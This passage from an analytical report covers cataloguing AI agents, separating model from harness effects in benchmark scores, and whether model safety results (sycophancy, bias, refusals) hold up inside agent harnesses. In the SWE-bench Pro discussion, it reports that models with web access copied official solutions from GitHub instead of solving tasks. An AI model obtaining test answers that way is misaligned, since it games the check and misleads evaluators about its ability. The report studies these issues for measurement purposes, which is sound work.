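Another objection is that the layers are merging. Developers increasingly train tool use into the model, and some train it for one particular harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Cursor fine-tuned Composer 2.5, a model made for its coding product, within the product's harness so that the two would work well together. The article presents this as rejecting the usual contrast between improving models and improving harnesses.

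This objection has some merit. If a model runs in only one product, its row describes something no customer can get separately, and testing the model in another harness might understate its abilities. A buyer of Cursor would lose little if the catalogue had no row for Composer.

Cursor's history, however, shows that even closely fitted layers can change separately. The company built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released for anyone to use. In November 2026 Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*. If it does, the product will keep its name while its base model changes, and a catalogue that didn't separate the two would have nowhere to record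 the change.

### Shared parts and linked records

Leaving out libraries can hide faults that many agents share, as the settings fault in the Claude Agent SDK showed. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report finding more such faults while building a system for testing agents. They fixed many bugs in LiteLLM, a library that lets one program call different companies' models. LiteLLM did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first, which presumably affected any agent that called GPT-5 through it. When OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for two other models, several harnesses stopped working.

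Bommasani and colleagues compare this situation with the car industry. When a batch of brakes is faulty, the American road safety agency can have every car with those brakes recalled. When several makes of car develop the same fault, investigators can trace it to a common part. In 2023 Bommasani and colleagues doubted that a warning about a faulty dataset or model would reliably reach the people who had built on it.

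Their remedy was to record dependencies, and a catalogue of agents can do the same. Each product keeps its own row, and the row links to separate records for the model and the framework. Write $D(a)$ for the things that went into building $a$. The company with two models ($M_1$ and $M_2$), one toolkit ($F$) and three products might have these links:

$$D(P_1) = \{M_1, F\} \qquad D(P_2) = \{M_1, F\} \qquad D(P_3) = \{M_2\}$$

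If someone finds a flaw in the toolkit, the links lead to $P_1$ and $P_2$. If users instead report the same strange behaviour in $P_1$ and $P_2$ but not in $P_3$, the links narrow the search to $M_1$ and $F$. The links don't show which is at fault, because both products use both. An engineer would have to run $P_1$ with the other model to find out.

Linking the records also leaves the counts unchanged. The company still has safety reports for 0 of 3 products and 2 of 2 models. From the links, a reader can see that all 3 products run on a model with a report. This is reassuring only to the extent that a model's safety results still apply once the model is inside a product.

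### When the link is secret

Bommasani and colleagues found that the dependencies of commercial products were often almost entirely unknown. When Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, for example, its announcement did not mention Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a developer identified the parent model within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program on his machine and reading the model's ID in an outgoing request. If Cursor had replaced that ID with a name of its own, the developer would probably have learned nothing, and a catalogue compiled from public documents would have listed Composer 2 as a model with no parent.

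The company then confirmed the connection. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that roughly a quarter of the total training compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor would then have used three times as much compute as the original model, nine times the threshold of one-third in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. By that measure, Composer 2 could well be a new model with Cursor as its provider. The record therefore needs to link the product to Composer 2, and Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5. Without the second link, a reader would miss any fault that came from Moonshot. Linking the product directly to Kimi K2.5 would leave out Cursor's own training, which was roughly three-quarters of the total.

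Where a company won't say what it uses, a catalogue can at best show that the information is missing, and nobody can trace a fault through an entry marked "unknown". Bommasani and colleagues write "unknown" when the information must exist but they could not find it, and "none" when they looked for something that may not exist, such as a feedback form. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a developer credit for saying that it lacks a piece of information, provided it names the party that has it. A product company could do the same for its model's training data.

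### When the link keeps changing

A correct link can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice while customers keep sending requests to the same address. Services that resell access to many models, such as OpenRouter, could supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. In either case, even an honest company may not know exactly which model its agent is running.

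If one product in twenty changed its model each week, only about 26 per cent of the catalogue's links between products and models would still be correct after half a year ($0.95^{26} \approx 0.26$). A yearly catalogue could therefore be mostly wrong about models well before its next edition. Recording the date of each check would at least warn readers that a link may be out of date. Wan and colleagues score developers on whether they publish a change log and a versioning policy. To keep up with frequent changes, though, compilers would need an automatic feed from the companies, and few companies have an obvious reason to provide one.

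### Other catalogues, other units

OpenAI's o3 has appeared in two catalogues. The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index listed it as an agent, and Wan and colleagues scored it as OpenAI's flagship model. They wanted to know how transparent AI developers are, so they scored 13 companies, each represented by one model, on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. A company that only builds products on other people's models could answer few of those 34.

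The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the test, since only nine indicators stayed the same and several became stricter. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and the compilers read the fall as a decline in openness. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* also covers 13 model providers, but examines how well they document effects after release.

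Kapoor and colleagues wanted to compare performance, so they report each result for a model and harness together, on a particular set of test tasks. Earlier results were hard to compare because researchers had rarely kept the harness the same. Only two of the nine task sets that Kapoor and colleagues chose already had results for four or more of their models with the same harness. Some of their harnesses come from research projects, so a high place on the leaderboard doesn't mean that anyone uses that model and harness together.

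Stein analyses tools because they determine what an agent can act on. ChatGPT can't open a user's Google Drive, for instance, until the user gives it a suitable tool. Stein collected tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software, from 19,388 published servers (small programs that each offer one or more tools). This can reveal a trend early. Somebody published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own chat product and eight months before OpenAI did. UK financial authorities took part in a trial that used the method to watch for tools that make payments. The method is weak at measuring usage. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download shows only that someone installed a tool, not whether an agent called it or which agent did.

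None of these catalogues would help someone who receives a suspicious message from an agent find out whose agent it is. Alan Chan, first author of the 2023 paper on the four properties of agency, has worked on several proposals to attach identifiers to individual agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that an identifier could connect an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) contrasts such identifiers with system cards. If two accountants used the same add-in, one system card would cover both running copies, but each copy would have its own ID.

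*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an ID would let someone stop the one agent causing harm, much as an operating system can restrict a single program. It also warns that attackers could steal IDs or use them to single out particular agents and their users. A website that serves both agents and ordinary software would find it hard to require an ID, because ordinary programs don't have one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can use to refer to the agent.

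| Catalogue or proposal | Unit of entry | Question it suits | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index | A product | What can this agent do, and who supplies it? | How one customer has set it up |
| Wan and colleagues | A company, through one flagship model | How open are developers? | Most of the company's other models |
| Bommasani and colleagues | A dataset, model or application | What depends on what? | Dependencies that companies keep secret |
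| Kapoor and colleagues | A model and harness on a set of tasks | Which combination performs best? | Whether anyone uses it |
| Stein | A tool | What are agents able to act on? | Which agent called the tool |
| Agent identifiers | A running agent | Whose agent did this? | Agents without an ID |

An inventory needs a counting rule even for running agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, points out that a running agent is often a tree of processes. The main program starts the servers that supply its tools, and these may in turn operate shells and browsers. If the accountant's agent used two connectors and a browser, a list of processes might show four items for one agent. The same computer might also hold configuration files for an agent that is installed but not running, and the rule has to cover whether to count that agent too.

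## How much of a benchmark score belongs to the model and how much to the harness

Kapoor and colleagues report every test result for a model and a harness together, but most published scores are listed under the model's name alone. Leaving out the harness would be harmless if each harness added the same number of points to every model, because the models would then rank in the same order in every harness. During 2026, several groups tested this by running the same models in several harnesses. The harness accounts for nearly all the differences between scores in some of their results and almost none in others.

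### A two-by-two example

Let $B(M,H)$ be the benchmark score of model $M$ in harness $H$, such as the percentage of test tasks completed. Suppose two models each run in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Model B | 56 | 54 | 55 |
| Average | 53 | 57 | 55 |

One can write each score as a sum of four parts:

$$B(M,H) = \mu + \alpha_M + \beta_H + \gamma_{MH}$$

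Here $\mu$ is the average of all four scores, 55. The model term $\alpha_M$ is the model's average minus $\mu$, and the harness term $\beta_H$ is the harness's average minus $\mu$. The *interaction* $\gamma_{MH}$ is how far a pair's score is above or below the sum of $\mu$ and these two terms. Both models average 55, so both model terms are zero, while the harness terms are −2 for harness 1 and +2 for harness 2. Without an interaction, model A would score 53 in harness 1. It scores 50, so the interaction is −3. The other three interactions are also 3 points in size.

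The variance of the scores is their average squared distance from $\mu$. When every model has run in every harness, it splits exactly:

$$\underbrace{13}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{harness}} + \underbrace{9}_{\text{interaction}}$$

Model B leads by 6 points in harness 1, and model A leads by 6 in harness 2. The model term is zero because these leads cancel out, but the choice of model still matters a good deal to anyone who has already settled on a harness. A leaderboard that used only one harness would show a clear winner without showing that the other harness reverses the order.

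Researchers differ in where they count the interaction. Zhang and colleagues calculate a harness variance for each model (25 for A and 1 for B, so 13 on average) and a model variance for each harness (9 in both). *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, points out that the interaction enters both averages, which is why the average model variance here is 9 even though the two models are equally good overall. *MedicalHarness* also defines a "harness share" that adds the interaction to the harness term. In the example, this share would be 100 per cent, and a "model share" defined the same way would be 69 per cent.

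### The argument that the harness matters more

In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues argued that on long tasks, among leading models of similar ability, the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They reason that a model in an agent loop can correct a mistake only if the harness feeds back some sign of it. A better model makes fewer mistakes but still depends on the harness to learn that an edit failed. They exclude short tasks and models of very unequal ability from their claim. They say it would count against the claim if an experiment on long tasks with comparable models found that the average model variance exceeded the average harness variance.

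Zhang and colleagues draw some of their evidence from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45.9 per cent in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models when all ran in SEAL. But public harnesses differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment.

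The study tested three models, whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of each other, in three purpose-built harnesses. The minimal harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and never retried a failed tool. The improved one shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried after failures. The full one also checked each step, detected loops and could return to an earlier checkpoint. Each model-harness pair attempted the same 100 tasks twice. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which an agent succeeds if its change passes the project's hidden tests.

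| Tasks completed (%) | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Of the total variance of 19.0, the model accounts for 0.6, the harness for 16.7 and the interaction between them for 1.8. In the logs, models in the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had found, while the full harness caught failed edits and test commands that had not run any tests. These differences may explain the harness's large share of the variance.

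Zhang and colleagues chose similar models and built very different harnesses, so the harness was likely to account for a large share of the variance. The result still holds without the minimal harness, when the choice of harness accounts for 6.7 of the remaining variance and the choice of model for 0.3. The reversals in the models' order are weaker evidence. They count six in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a gap of half a point, which is one task in 200 attempts.

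The grid shows that harness features can affect a benchmark score more than the choice among similar models, but it can't show whether the harnesses people use differ that much. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their ratio holds elsewhere.

### Harnesses in common use

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses that anyone can download. Of these, mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

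| Tasks completed (%) | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They report that the task accounts for 32 per cent of the variance, the model for 2.7 per cent and the harness for 0.3 per cent. These figures describe single pass-or-fail attempts, so they are hard to compare with the grid of Zhang and colleagues. Most of the variance comes from differences in task difficulty and from chance, and much of it cancels out in an average over 642 tasks. Of the variance due to the model, the harness and their interaction, the model accounts for 80 per cent, the harness for 9 per cent and the interaction for 11 per cent. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the corresponding shares were 3, 88 and 10 per cent.

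The model's share is large mainly because Inkling is weaker than the other two models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both completed at least 95 per cent of the tasks in every harness, so changing the harness made little difference to their scores. This experiment does not refute Zhang and colleagues' claim, because they limit it to comparable models.

Dan and colleagues give a reason to be careful with older results on SWE-bench Pro. They repaired or dropped 480 of its 731 tasks, many because correct solutions could fail. They found that a leading model with internet access had copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. A harness with web tools could therefore have scored higher for a reason that has little to do with programming. This could have contributed to the 9.5 points Claude Opus 4.5 gained in Claude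 Code, though nobody has shown that it explains the gain.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of much longer tasks, also found larger differences between models than between harnesses. Its tasks are projects that had taken professionals days or weeks, in fields from finance to manufacturing. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running the same model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Some of that gap is expected, because twelve scores tend to spread further than five. If scores followed a bell curve, the range of twelve would be about 40 per cent wider, and correcting for this would reduce 16.8 to about 12, which is still more than the span across harnesses. But the models were not selected to be close in ability, and most of the figures come from single runs.

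### What a plain rerun changes

An unchanged agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next because the model's outputs are partly random. A score gap between two harnesses therefore means little until we know how much the score varies when the same model and harness are run again. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this variation with seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They cut off internet access because 71 per cent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in early runs had fetched the official fix.

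On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, they counted how many tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse:

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The harness | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as running the same agent again. No harness scored highest with all seven models. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of about 445 tasks, on which Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points (90 per cent interval −0.9 to +1.2).

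One result shows that a single run can mislead about harness effects. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han also calculated that a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks detects a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Many published comparisons use too few tasks by this standard. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a model's score can move by as much as 0.267 between harnesses, a difference of 4 tasks out of 15. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of at most 8 points, but Liu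 and Han note that it ran each of its 50 tasks only once and that only the largest difference is distinguishable from zero.

The grid of Zhang and colleagues includes reruns, and in all nine pairs the two runs scored surprisingly close, within one point of each other on 100 tasks. Other researchers, whom Liu and Han cite, ran unchanged agents ten times on all 500 tasks and found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The harness gaps in the grid are larger, at 8.5 to 13 points, so noise is unlikely to explain them, though it could easily explain the changes in the models' order.

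Harnesses differ more clearly in running cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a fortyfold difference in token use. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks passed. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the model, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code. A catalogue that records cost therefore has to record it for each combination of model and harness.

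### Pairs that do unusually well or badly

Harness effects that average out across models can still be large for one model. In Liu and Han's experiments, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger task set, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks. OpenCode probably trailed with Qwen because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length, as Claude Code did. OpenCode lost 33 attempts that ended at this limit.

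In *SciWorkBench*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) scored agents on 98 laboratory science tasks. They ran four of the models in both Claude Code and Codex, which makes the study a close real-life counterpart to the two-by-two example.

| Mean score | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 |
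| Average | 37.1 | 37.2 |

The two harnesses have almost the same average score, so the harness alone explains practically none of the variance. The interaction between model and harness accounts for 53 per cent, and the model for 47 per cent. The choice of harness can therefore still matter for a particular model. A customer who ran Gemini 3.5 Flash in Claude Code would lose 15 points, which the bottom row alone does not show.

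*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of ten models and seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. No harness was best for every model. The model accounts for 51 per cent of the variance in the scores, the harness for 11 per cent and the interaction between the two for 38 per cent. Much of the interaction comes from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in the OpenCode harness and 25.9 in Goose. Without that model, the shares are 71, 11 and 17 per cent.

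Yao and colleagues found part of the problem in the logs they inspected. Qwen made 69 requests for tools that Goose does not have, 68 of them for a file reader. Models are meant to read text files through Goose's command line, and other models switched to doing so. The fault lay in the combination, since Qwen worked reasonably well in most other harnesses and Goose worked with most other models.

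Yao and colleagues also checked whether a customer could benefit from such differences. They picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then tested those choices on the rest. Matching harnesses to models in this way raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 points over using one harness for all models, but barely changed the mean score. The interaction between model and harness is therefore real, but apart from avoiding a few bad pairs, choosing a harness to suit the model helps less than a reader would expect from the raw table.

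Which harness scores highest also depends on the kind of task. *A²E* (2026) ran nine harnesses with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. CrewAI came first on web research, and Anthropic's SDK came first on conversations that involve using tools.

### Why the results differ

The table below compares the grids by showing each one's results as shares of the variance in average scores. Where researchers ran each model-harness pair only once, the last column also includes chance variation from that run.

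| Study | Models | Harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen to be close | 3, built to differ | 3% | 88% | 10% |
| Dan and colleagues | 3, one of them weaker | 3 in common use | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Liu and Han, 45 hard tasks | 7, far apart | 3 in common use | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| The same, middle models only | 4, fairly close | 3 in common use | 56% | 2% | 42% |
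| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 in common use | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| *SciWorkBench* | 4 | 2 in common use | 47% | 0% | 53% |

The two rows for Liu and Han show that the model's share depends on which models are compared. The weakest of their seven models passed about 12 of the 45 hard tasks, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, passed about 37. When only the four models that averaged 19 to 24 passes are included, the model's share falls from 96 to 56 per cent, even though the harnesses are the same. A statement such as "the harness accounts for 9 per cent of the score" therefore applies only to a particular set of models and harnesses, and adding one very weak model would lower the percentage.

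Task length should also matter if Zhang and colleagues are right that a longer run gives a harness more chances to help or hurt. The evidence is mixed. OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 14 points on the hard tasks and under 2 on the larger set, which fits that prediction. But harnesses differed by only 4.9 points on the very long tasks of *Agents' Last Exam*. The limits researchers set may matter as much as task length. Zhang and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 steps, which penalises any harness that wastes steps, while Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes and any number of steps.

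Some apparent harness effects come from the way researchers connected a harness to the test. Liu and Han cite a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter (the code that passes tasks to the harness and returns its answers) and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. A customer who never runs the benchmark would not encounter that 54-point gap. Dan and colleagues had a smaller problem of this kind, losing 13 attempts because Pi and OpenCode used a different version of a supporting program from the grader's. Qwen's trouble with Goose, however, would affect a customer who combined the two in ordinary use.

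Companies also tune harnesses to their own models, which may explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better in Claude Code than in SEAL. Liu and Han found little of this advantage in a newer model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 other tasks, it scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own harness than in the other three harnesses. The effect can be much larger when a developer trains a model on one harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost as many as 29 points in a different harness. Cursor's Composer 2.5, which was trained inside Cursor's product, might lose points in the same way, but none of these experiments included it.

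It is hard to tell from a public leaderboard whether a high score comes from a good model or a tuned harness. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified with methods from educational testing, where a similar question arises about pupils and schools. The model accounts for 53 per cent of the variance in ability, the harness for 38 and the particular combination of the two for 9. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one harness. If a company submits its model only in its own harness, and nobody else uses that harness, the results cannot show whether the model or the harness is responsible for the score.

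Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model was paired with at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models. The harness's share fell to 14 per cent and the model's rose to 81. Because there were only ten models and ten harnesses, the harness's share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. The shares were similar on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with five attempts at each, with 88 per cent for the model, 8 for the harness and 4 for the pairing of the two.

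### Whether another harness would give the same ranking

A leaderboard can mislead readers about which model is better even when the variance shares look reassuring. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models on the same tasks. Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where agents use websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where they reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. The value for Online-Mind2Web could plausibly be as high as 0.58.

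Adding tasks does not solve the problem. If a benchmark had unlimited tasks, the reliability of its ranking of models would be

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MH}^2 / n_H}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ is the variance of the interaction and $n_H$ is the number of harnesses. Suppose the first is 4 and the second is 9. With one harness the reliability is 4/13, or 0.31, however many tasks the agents attempt. With nine harnesses it is 4/5, or 0.80. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web only from 0.148 to 0.153.

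The same leaderboards rank model-harness pairs very reliably. Hardy and colleagues put the reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 for these pairs, compared with 0.148 to 0.841 for models. The rankings are therefore much more dependable for choosing between two finished agents than for choosing a model to build on.

### Whose name goes on the score

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. In a *locked-harness* test, every model runs in the same harness. This gives a fair ranking for that harness, and it is cheap, but it can't reveal whether the ranking would change elsewhere. In a *factorial* test, every model runs in every harness, which allows the researcher to measure the interaction. The smallest useful version has two models and two harnesses. (The "locked protocol" in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* is something else. It fixes network access and grading and leaves the harness free.)

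Factorial tests can be inexpensive. Zhang and colleagues ran their whole three-by-three grid for about 216 dollars. Repeating every model-harness pair on several benchmarks takes far more work. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compares three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four runs of each, totaling 35,472 planned attempts.

A factorial test also gives a rough way to judge whether one model is better than another. The gap between them should be larger than the amount it typically shifts when both models move to a new harness, which is about $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of the interaction. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, that shift is 1.9 points, and the three models' averages differ by only 0.8 to 1.8 points, so the grid doesn't support ranking them. In the experiment of Dan and colleagues, the shift is about 2.1 points. Inkling trails GLM-5.3 by 7.7 points, which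 is enough to call it weaker on these tasks, but Kimi K3's lead of 0.9 points over GLM-5.3 is too small to call it better. Small grids tend to understate the interaction, so a gap only slightly larger than the typical shift is weak evidence.

For a catalogue, the design of the test decides what an entry can claim:

| What the researchers ran | What a catalogue can record |
|---|---|
| One model in one harness | A score for the pair |
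| Each company's model in its own harness | Scores for the products, with no ranking of the models |
| Several models in one harness | A ranking of the models in that named harness |
| Several models in several harnesses, with gaps well above the interaction and rerun noise | A score under the model's name, with its range across harnesses |
| Several models in several harnesses, with smaller gaps | Scores for the pairs only |

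A locked-harness ranking can still be a fair guide when the models differ widely. Bulut compared models' ability in a common reference harness with estimates that excluded it, and found a correlation of 0.95. This figure reflects the wide range of models on public leaderboards, and is little help in ranking two models of similar ability.

A compiler also cannot safely copy a model's score into the row for an untested product. Bulut tried to predict the results of 36 runs from the model and the harness alone, using data that included each model and each harness but not the two together. The predictions missed by 7.4 percentage points on average. Using the average of the model's other runs missed by 7.2, so knowing the harness did not improve the predictions.

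## Whether a model's safety results carry over to the agent built on it

Most safety benchmarks test a model on its own, as Gringras (2026) notes in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. Someone who wants to know whether an agent is safe may therefore have only its model's results, and may reason like this:

1. The model passed its safety tests.
2. This agent runs on that model.
3. So the agent is safe in the same respects.

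The conclusion needs another premise, which is that the tested behaviour stays the same when the input format, tools and permissions change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, call this premise "scaffold-generalization". Let $S(M,H)$ be the share of test cases that model $M$ handles safely in harness $H$, and let $H_0$ stand for direct use, where the tester sends each question straight to the model. The premise is then:

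$$S(M,H) \approx S(M,H_0)$$

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that a model's safety results carry over to the agent built on it, because an agent's situation differs in four ways from that of a model answering a questionnaire. A questionnaire states the morally important fact plainly, while the agent in their example would have to notice it in an email among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. The agent also chooses its own sequence of actions instead of picking a listed answer. It gets feedback over many steps, and its harness adds memory and prompts for planning. They concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the question is still open.

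### The same questions in four settings

Gringras tested the premise on six leading models from February 2026. The 2,617 test items came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses:

- *ReAct*, a loop in which the model reasons and may call a calculator, a text search or a scratchpad
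- a *critic* design, in which a second copy of the model reviews the answer and the first may revise it
- *map-reduce*, in which the model splits the task into sub-questions, answers them separately and combines the results

After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. On average across models and benchmarks, 75.9 per cent of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1 per cent with ReAct, 75.0 with the critic and 68.6 with map-reduce. The drops for ReAct and the critic were within the 2-point margin Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or one more unsafe answer in every 14.

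The critic's average effect is small because larger effects on individual benchmarks mostly cancel out. On bias questions where the passage states the answer, the critic lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. Accuracy rose slightly on questions the passage doesn't answer. The bias benchmark has equal numbers of both, so the net loss was about 7.6 points. Gains on truthfulness and sycophancy offset most of that loss. ReAct's result is more reassuring because its effect was within 2 points on three of the four benchmarks.

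The models differ considerably in sycophancy. The table gives the share of answers that did not defer to the user. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro because a different Gemini model answered the sycophancy items.

| Non-sycophantic answers (%) | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 47.2 | 50.2 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 30.4 |
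| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 15.6 | 29.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 34.2 |

In map-reduce, Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points, from first place to third, while Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points. The average barely moved, so a buyer who knew only the average effect would have been badly wrong about either model. If we split the variance in this table as for capability scores, the model accounts for 79 per cent, the harness for about 1 per cent and the interaction between them for 20 per cent.

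The sub-questions may explain this. Opus's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions for half the items, and its final answers to those items were non-sycophantic only 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 46.0 per cent for the other items, which was close to its direct score. Llama's sub-questions mentioned them for only a quarter of the items, so splitting the task may have made it less likely to agree with the user. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and the items with and without such mentions may differ in other ways.

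### Lost answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice. In map-reduce, the call that splits the task receives the whole question with its options, but each worker call receives only a sub-question. The final call receives the original question again and must use the workers' answers to pick an option. When Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs, half the inputs to the splitting call contained answer options, but only 8 of 423 worker inputs did.

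Gringras then put the options back into every worker's input and reran 200 bias and truthfulness items on five models. Opus gave 189 safe answers directly, 157 in ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. The share of the loss recovered was:

$$\frac{186-157}{189-157} = \frac{29}{32} \approx 91\%$$

DeepSeek recovered 66 per cent, Mistral 63 per cent and GPT-5.2 40 per cent, while Llama recovered nothing. The new version also included an instruction for the workers to consider the options, which may account for part of the gain.

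Gringras calls the 7.3-point loss "operationally real", since anyone who ran these benchmarks in this harness would see it, but does not read it as a matching loss of underlying safety. Changing the question format can move scores as much as map-reduce did. In a separate experiment, five models answered the same items with and without options:

| Safe or correct answers (%) | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
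|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7 | 53.3 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3 | 85.0 |
| Social bias | 94.3 | 99.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4 | 76.2 |

GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in one format and Opus in the other. The scoring method changed with the format, from a program that extracts the chosen letter to a language model that judges the text, so some of each gap may come from the scoring.

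These figures don't fully explain the map-reduce loss, because open-ended questions raised the bias and truthfulness scores, while map-reduce lowered them. The loss may come from having to choose a lettered option from answers to narrower questions, but Gringras did not isolate the cause.

Few customers give an agent multiple-choice questions, so the 7.3-point loss does not predict how much less safe a real map-reduce product would be. But the experiment shows that a harness can drop part of a request before the model works on it, and in a real product that part could be a condition the customer cared about. A map-reduce design can avoid this by showing every worker the original question. On 50 bias items with DeepSeek, a chain built this way in LangChain lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28.

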